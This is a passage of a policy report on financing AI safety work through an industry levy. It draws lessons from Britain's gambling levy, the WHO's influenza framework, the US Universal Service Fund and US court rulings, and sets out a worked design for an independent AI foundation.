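Ownership seems to matter most when a government is short of money. Ohio's legislature could take back a state-created endowment, but it had no claim on the American Legacy Foundation's. Florida and Oklahoma got some of the same protection by putting their rules in their state constitutions, which legislators could not change alone. Amending the US Constitution is far harder, so Congress would have to give the money away, for instance to a nonprofit, to reliably protect it from a later Congress. It would then lose the power to redirect the money if AI risks changed.

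Six cases cannot show how much each feature contributed. The Truth Initiative had all four features, so its record doesn't show which ones it needed. It also had an easier job than the Department of Energy, because it could buy advertising within weeks and didn't need a state's permission to bury nuclear waste. The states' tobacco programmes allow a fairer comparison because they began with similar income from similar settlements. A study of states' prevention budgets before and after they adopted or lost constitutional protection would be more convincing than a comparison between a nuclear waste programme and an advertising campaign, but it would measure only whether the money reached its purpose. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the spending worked, and only the Truth Initiative among these funds has produced such evidence in any depth.

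## How a fund can be kept apart from the regulator

Keeping a fund apart from the regulator means deciding who sets the rate, who collects the money, who holds it and who spends it. Three existing systems that charge an industry for a public purpose divide these jobs differently.

| System | Sets the charge | Collects | Holds the money | Decides the spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British gambling levy | Ministers, with Parliament's approval | Gambling regulator | Gambling regulator, until ministers approve payment | Health service, research funder and public health bodies |
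| World Health Organization (WHO) influenza contribution | An international agreement fixes the total, and a formula divides it | WHO | WHO | WHO's director-general, within shares that member states approve |
| US Universal Service Fund | Telecoms regulator, every quarter | Private nonprofit company | US Treasury | Nonprofit company, under the regulator's rules |

### Britain's gambling levy

In 2005, Parliament gave ministers the power to charge gambling companies a levy, but no government used it for two decades. Instead, every licensed company had to give an amount of its choice each year to organisations that research, prevent or treat gambling harm. In *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024), the culture ministry said that many companies paid less than their fair share and that people suspected the industry of influencing where the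 money went.

The compulsory levy began in April 2025. Companies pay a percentage of their gross gambling yield, the money customers stake minus their winnings. The government's guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*, lists rates of 1.1% for online gambling, 0.5% for casinos and betting shops, and 0.2% for bingo halls. The ministry charges online companies more because some of their products have higher rates of problem gambling and because shops cost more to run. Each bill is based on the previous year's yield, so nobody has to forecast it.

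The ministry planned a separate category for the four largest companies but dropped the idea because a merger or sale could change which companies belonged in it. An AI levy that named its payers would have the same problem.

The gambling regulator has little power over the levy money. According to the Gambling Commission's *Statutory Gambling Levy*, the ministry sets the rates and the overall direction of spending, while the commission collects the payments, pursues companies that don't pay and publishes the receipts. The commission had asked the government to set the conditions for approving levy spending because it did not think "the industry regulator" should do so.

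Half of the money goes to NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments for treatment, 30% to public health bodies for prevention, and 20% to research. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, runs most of the research programme, and the commission gets a small part for studies related to its own duties. In the Netherlands, by contrast, the gambling regulator chose the three organisations that would receive the addiction money.

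British ministers could change these shares fairly easily, because the regulations that created the levy don't mention them. The spending bodies are independent of the industry but not of the government, much like the bodies that replaced the Minerals Management Service, which all answered to one cabinet secretary.

### The levy's first results

The gambling levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, against a forecast of £90 million to £100 million, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). The forecast was only a rough guide to need, because the ministry had based it on the cost of similar services in other areas of health and admitted that it lacked the evidence to calculate what gambling harm costs society. A government setting an AI levy would know even less about the harm it wanted to prevent.

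England's public health office has provisionally awarded £39.7 million over two years to 40 charities and community groups, according to *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations* (Evans, 2026). The grants range from £25,900 to just over £4 million. Local councils get another £12 million a year under a formula that favours poorer areas. *Gambling harm prevention* (2026), the official explanation of that formula, acknowledges that there isn't enough evidence to match the money accurately to gambling harm in each area.

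Charities applied for the grants in an open competition. The call for applications, *Gambling Harms Prevention*, required them to stop taking money from the gambling industry, except the National Lottery, from 1 April 2026. They also had to redesign any materials made with the industry's help and commit to having no board members with links to it. Councils had to declare that their decisions were independent of the industry.

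The change of system disrupted funding. SBC News (2026) reports that the income of GambleAware, a charity that distributed the companies' voluntary payments, fell from £86.5 million in 2023/24 to £29.7 million the next year. Companies had cut their contributions before the levy replaced them. GambleAware closed in March 2026, and tight timetables for awarding the new grants put some services at risk. The ministry had to set up a three-month emergency fund, according to Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026).

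Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware* (2026) reports the charity's warning that nobody would lead the new system and that its separate spending bodies had no common strategy. NHS England had also rejected a single system for clinical reporting, so staff might miss suicidal patients who moved between services. GambleAware isn't a neutral judge, because it was losing its own role, but its warning also applies to AI. If one body paid for cyber defence, another for disease surveillance and a third for model testing, they might all miss a threat that involved all three areas.

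The new prevention grants started only in April 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the levy reduces gambling harm.

### How drug companies pay for influenza preparedness

The WHO can't tax anyone, but it collects $28 million a year from companies that make influenza vaccines, drugs and tests, according to its *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. The companies pay in return for using the WHO's network of laboratories, which collects influenza viruses from around the world and identifies the ones that might cause a pandemic.

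Companies make the payments under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which member states adopted in 2011. Member states estimated that the network costs about $56.5 million a year to run and set the total payment at half of that, about $28 million. A formula divides the total among the companies, mainly according to their sales of influenza products. No official gains if those sales grow, because the total stays the same. However, the total hasn't changed for years, so inflation has eroded its value.

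Most of the money helps countries with weak health systems prepare for a pandemic, according to WHO's *Influenza*. A smaller part stays in reserve for the next pandemic, and some pays for running the framework. Until 2017, the split was 70% for preparedness and 30% for the reserve. Member states approve the shares through the WHO's executive board. The director-general decides on the spending with advice from an independent group of experts, and companies can comment but have no vote.

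The WHO assesses vaccines that United Nations agencies want to buy, though it is not a regulator in the usual sense. Its director-general therefore oversees both the companies' payments and a decision that matters to them. A cautious government would separate those two jobs.

This scheme raises far more than the Cali Fund, the nearly empty United Nations fund for nature, though both ask drug companies to pay for biological material or data. One likely reason is that vaccine makers need a continuing service from the WHO's laboratories, whereas anybody can download genetic data without paying. An international AI fund would therefore have a better chance of raising money if it offered developers something they needed regularly, such as warnings about new attacks on their models. Under the influenza framework, manufacturers also sign contracts promising vaccines or drugs for a future pandemic.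 AI developers could similarly promise cyber-defence tools for use during a large attack.

### The Universal Service Fund

The US Universal Service Fund spends more than $8 billion a year on phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural clinics. Telecoms companies contribute a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international calls, and most pass the charge on to customers.

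The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the industry's regulator, makes the rules. A private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, does most of the daily work. Every quarter it estimates what the programmes will cost and how much revenue the companies will have, and the rate follows by division:

rate = expected cost of the programmes ÷ expected revenue

If the programmes need $1.8 billion and the companies expect $5 billion of revenue, the rate is 36%. It takes effect unless the FCC objects within 14 days.

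Telephone, cable and internet companies have nine of the roughly 20 seats on the administrator's board, and schools, libraries, health providers, consumers and state officials have most of the others. Many directors therefore represent groups that pay the charge or receive the money. The FCC limits the harm this can do by choosing the directors from the groups' nominees and forbidding the administrator to make policy or interpret unclear rules. The money has been in the Treasury since 2018, when the FCC moved it out of a private bank.

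The fund's income is secure, but the rate rose from about 6% in 2000 to 36% in mid-2025. Customers moved from long-distance calls to internet services that don't pay the charge, so the rate on the remaining revenue had to rise. An AI levy that guaranteed the fund's income without a maximum rate could see similar increases if developers found an untaxed substitute for the computing it covered.

### What the Supreme Court allows

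Consumers' Research, a conservative group, argued in court that the Universal Service Fund was unconstitutional because Congress had handed its taxing power to the FCC by not setting a rate or a maximum, and because the FCC had handed that power to a private company. A federal appeals court agreed in 2024. In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

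Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance. The law specifies who pays and which kinds of service the money is for, and it tells the FCC to raise an amount "sufficient" for those services. The majority read that word as setting a maximum as well as a minimum, since the FCC may not collect more than the programmes need. It saw no point in requiring Congress to set a number, because Congress could comply by choosing an absurdly high one. It accepted the private company's role because the company only advised on the rate and the FCC remained responsible. The three dissenters thought that Congress itself should at least have set the rate or a maximum.

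A year earlier, the court had ruled on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which takes its budget from the Federal Reserve's earnings instead of a yearly appropriation. Lenders argued that this violated the rule that only Congress can appropriate money. The court disagreed by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is a law that identifies a source of public money and what it may be spent on. He pointed out that early American customs officers and the Post Office were funded from the money they collected.

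Together, these decisions leave Congress plenty of room to design an AI levy. It could order an agency to charge frontier developers enough to pay for a defined list of tests, and let the fund spend the money indefinitely without another vote. A law would be much easier to challenge in court if it let an agency raise any amount it liked for "AI safety", or let a private board set the rate with nobody in government able to overrule it.

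After the CFPB won in court, politicians still restricted its funding. In February 2025 its acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could request from 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses to 6.5%, both adjusted for inflation.

### What a simple majority can pass

Congress cut the CFPB's funding through budget reconciliation, which Faivre and Cen recommend for an AI tax because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. But reconciliation covers only budget matters. Under the Byrd rule, a senator can challenge any provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to some other aim. Supporters then need 60 votes to keep the provision.

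A levy clearly changes revenue, and grants clearly change spending. In 2022 Congress used reconciliation to bring back the oil tax that pays for Superfund clean-ups, and it could use the same process to create an AI levy, reserve the proceeds and authorise grants. The provisions must not add to the deficit after the period the bill covers, usually ten years, but a fund that spends only what its levy raises would meet that requirement.

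Congress almost certainly could not use reconciliation to make developers open their models to testers, because such a duty has little effect on the budget. A licensing system would face the same objection. Rules against conflicts of interest might survive if Congress wrote them as conditions for receiving a grant. Lawmakers often try to disguise policy as a budget item. In 2025 senators tied a ban on state AI laws to a small amount of federal money. The official who advises on the Byrd rule let a version through, but the Senate then voted 99 to one to remove the ban.

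A reconciliation bill could therefore produce a well-funded grant programme before the United States had a regulator with any power to inspect models.

### The Massachusetts trust fund

Massachusetts lawmakers have considered an AI trust fund that is separate from the regulator but has no levy and no safety purpose. The state Senate's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025) would create an Artificial Intelligence Innovation Trust Fund, financed by state appropriations, interest, and gifts or other contributions from any source. A joint legislative committee sent the bill (S2630) to the Senate on 16 October 2025, but it still needed the support of both chambers.

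The state's secretary of economic development would control the money, in consultation with the head of a public technology agency. The secretary could spend it on AI companies in favoured industries, programmes for entrepreneurs and AI research, none of which has to concern safety. The attorney general would enforce the bill's safety rules, which are in a separate part, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The bill doesn't send those penalties to the fund.

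Some of the bill's features would suit a safety fund. The secretary could spend the money without another vote of the legislature, and unspent money would stay in the fund at the end of the year. But the bill has no rules on conflicts of interest, so an AI developer could give to the fund while asking the secretary for a grant. The bill is also carelessly drafted. It lets the fund spend slightly ahead of its income based on a revenue estimate from the secretary of elder affairs, presumably a leftover from another law.

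### A worked design for an AI fund

The invented American fund below borrows from these systems. It would spend $1 billion a year, adjusted for inflation.

| Job | Who does it | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rate | Congress | A formula in the law, with a maximum of 1% |
| Collecting | Internal Revenue Service | A tax on AI chips sold in the United States |
| Holding the money | Treasury for up to 30 days, then an independent foundation | The foundation owns what it receives |
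| Spending | The foundation's board | Open competitions, within shares fixed by law |

The example taxes chip sales because they are the largest base and have few sellers. Chips are not a precise measure of danger, but a tax of about half a percent would do little economic harm. The formula has two steps:

levy total = $1 billion + (reserve goal − current reserve) ÷ 5

rate = levy total ÷ last year's taxable sales

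The reserve goal is also $1 billion. A new fund with no reserve would raise $1.2 billion in its first year, spend $1 billion and save the rest. If unspent money later brought the reserve to $2 billion, the levy total would fall to $800 million. The Nuclear Waste Fund had no rule that reduced collections when money went unspent.

Half of Nvidia's sales at the current rate would come to $215.2 billion a year. The table shows the first-year levy at that level and at three others.

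| Taxable sales | Rate needed | Rate charged | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| $430.4 billion | 0.28% | 0.28% | $1.2 billion |
| $215.2 billion | 0.56% | 0.56% | $1.2 billion |
| $107.6 billion | 1.12% | 1% | $1.08 billion |
| $53.8 billion | 2.23% | 1% | $538 million |

As in Britain, each company's bill would depend on the previous year's sales, so the fund's managers would know its income in advance. The maximum rate would prevent a steep rise like the one telephone customers have faced.

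The law would divide the yearly $1 billion into fixed amounts. The regulator would get $100 million for testing and inspection directly from the Treasury, before the foundation received anything. The foundation would give $300 million to safety research and $550 million to resilience. It would keep $50 million for its own staff, audits and studies of whether the grants worked.

Nine people would sit on the foundation's board for six-year terms, with three terms ending every two years. The national academies of science, engineering and medicine would choose three members, associations of governors and other state officials would choose three, and those six would choose the rest. The president would not appoint any of them. If the president appointed most of the board, courts might treat the foundation as part of the government, as the Supreme Court did with the passenger railway Amtrak, and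 the president might be able to dismiss board members.

Board members couldn't own shares in AI or chip companies, or work for one within three years before or after their terms. Outside experts would score the applications, and the foundation would publish the scores and its reasons for every award. It would have to use open competitions for all but small emergency grants.

An outside accounting firm would audit the foundation every year. The Government Accountability Office would check every three years whether the money had gone to its intended purpose, which an ordinary audit doesn't establish.

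### Capture of the board

Industry could still influence the board without having a seat on it. A member might hope to work for a developer once the three-year ban ends, or have friends at one. Developers could lobby the bodies that choose members. The universities and nonprofits that want grants could also capture the board, much as groups that benefit from the Universal Service Fund help run its administrator.

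The best protection is to give the board no power to license a model, punish a company or lower the levy, so that developers have little reason to influence it. Their main remaining reason would be to stop it from funding research that might embarrass them, such as a study of whether companies keep their safety promises. The foundation could make this harder by awarding some grants by lottery among all the proposals that reviewers consider good enough, as the British Academy does with some small research grants. A hostile board member could then block one of these proposals only by persuading the reviewers to score it as poor.

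Conflict-of-interest rules are harder to design for grant winners. Britain's ban on industry money would force Apollo Research, for example, to choose between the public fund and any further grants from the developers' AI Safety Fund. Many researchers also depend on free or early access to models. A workable rule might ban cash from developers for work the fund supports, require researchers to disclose any other support from developers, and allow access to models only on terms the developer offers to all qualified researchers.

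### Gains from more computing

If a fund's income came from a levy on chip sales, its staff and grant holders would have a reason to oppose any rule that slowed the construction of data centres. At a fixed rate of 0.56%, a doubling of chip sales would double the fund's first-year income to $2.4 billion.

The formula removes most of this incentive, because the rate falls when sales rise. The 1% maximum would take effect only in a deep slump, with taxable sales below $120 billion, and the fund's income would then depend on a recovery. Paying the regulator first would protect its $100 million even then.

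One weakness of a fixed total is that the need for safety work may grow with computing. The influenza contribution has already lost value, and adjusting for inflation would not be enough if AI became several times more dangerous. New Zealand's gambling levy offers a way to adjust the total. Officials set its rates to recover the approximate cost of the government's strategy on gambling harm, taking into account how many people seek help because of each type of gambling. Every five years, an AI fund could ask an outside body to estimate the cost of the necessary work, and Congress could then vote on a new total. The fund's supporters would lobby for a higher figure, but they would have to defend a list of projects, because the fund would not automatically collect more as the industry grew.

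### Raids by politicians

Congress can cancel funding it has already approved. In July 2025 it took back about $1.1 billion meant for the next two years of public broadcasting, which it had approved in advance partly to protect broadcasters from political pressure.

Moving the levy to a foundation within 30 days would put most of it out of the government's reach. The Truth Initiative kept its money for this reason, while Ohio's legislature took back an endowment that the state still controlled. But in 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency cancelled $20 billion of climate grants that were already in nonprofits' accounts at Citibank, and the bank froze the money. The agency had kept rights over those accounts under the grant agreements, so the law creating an AI fund should give the foundation full ownership and leave no agency with the power to cancel the transfer.

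Congress could still repeal the levy. A reserve of $1 billion would then keep the foundation running for about a year, or longer if it cut its grants. No ordinary law can bind a later Congress, so the realistic aim is to make any raid on the fund slow and visible and to protect the assets the foundation already holds.

The same independence would make a bad board hard to remove. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the levy to be renewed after 15 years, but the companies could then bargain over its terms. It might be better to let the six outside bodies' appointees dismiss a member for misconduct, and to let the Government Accountability Office sue if the foundation spends money on something the law doesn't allow.

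### A poor regulator or an ignorant fund

If all the industry's money went to an independent foundation, the regulator could be left with only what Congress chose to give it. It might have to judge a frontier model with a handful of engineers while the foundation gave out hundreds of millions of dollars for research. The regulator's fixed $100 million is meant to prevent this, and it is more than the $84 million that IFP estimates CAISI needs. Even if Congress responded by cutting the regulator's ordinary budget to nothing, the regulator would still have enough to do its main work.

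The foundation could instead know too little. The regulator's testers would see unreleased models, incident reports and perhaps classified intelligence, while the foundation's reviewers would mostly read published papers and might fund defences against outdated attacks. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would make this worse by excluding some of the people who understand frontier models best.

Britain's gambling system is a partial model. The Gambling Commission publishes "evidence roadmaps" that list what it needs to know, but the national research funder runs its own competitions and chooses the winners. An AI regulator could publish a similar list every year, and the foundation would have to explain publicly why it had left any item unfunded. The regulator could also lend the foundation engineers for a few months at a time, who would brief reviewers but not vote on grants.

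Former employees of AI companies could advise the foundation too, if they disclosed their shares and took no part in decisions that affected their old employers. A private foundation could pay them more than the civil service can. These arrangements would restore some of the companies' influence, but a board that knew nothing about frontier models would have to rely on developers to explain them.
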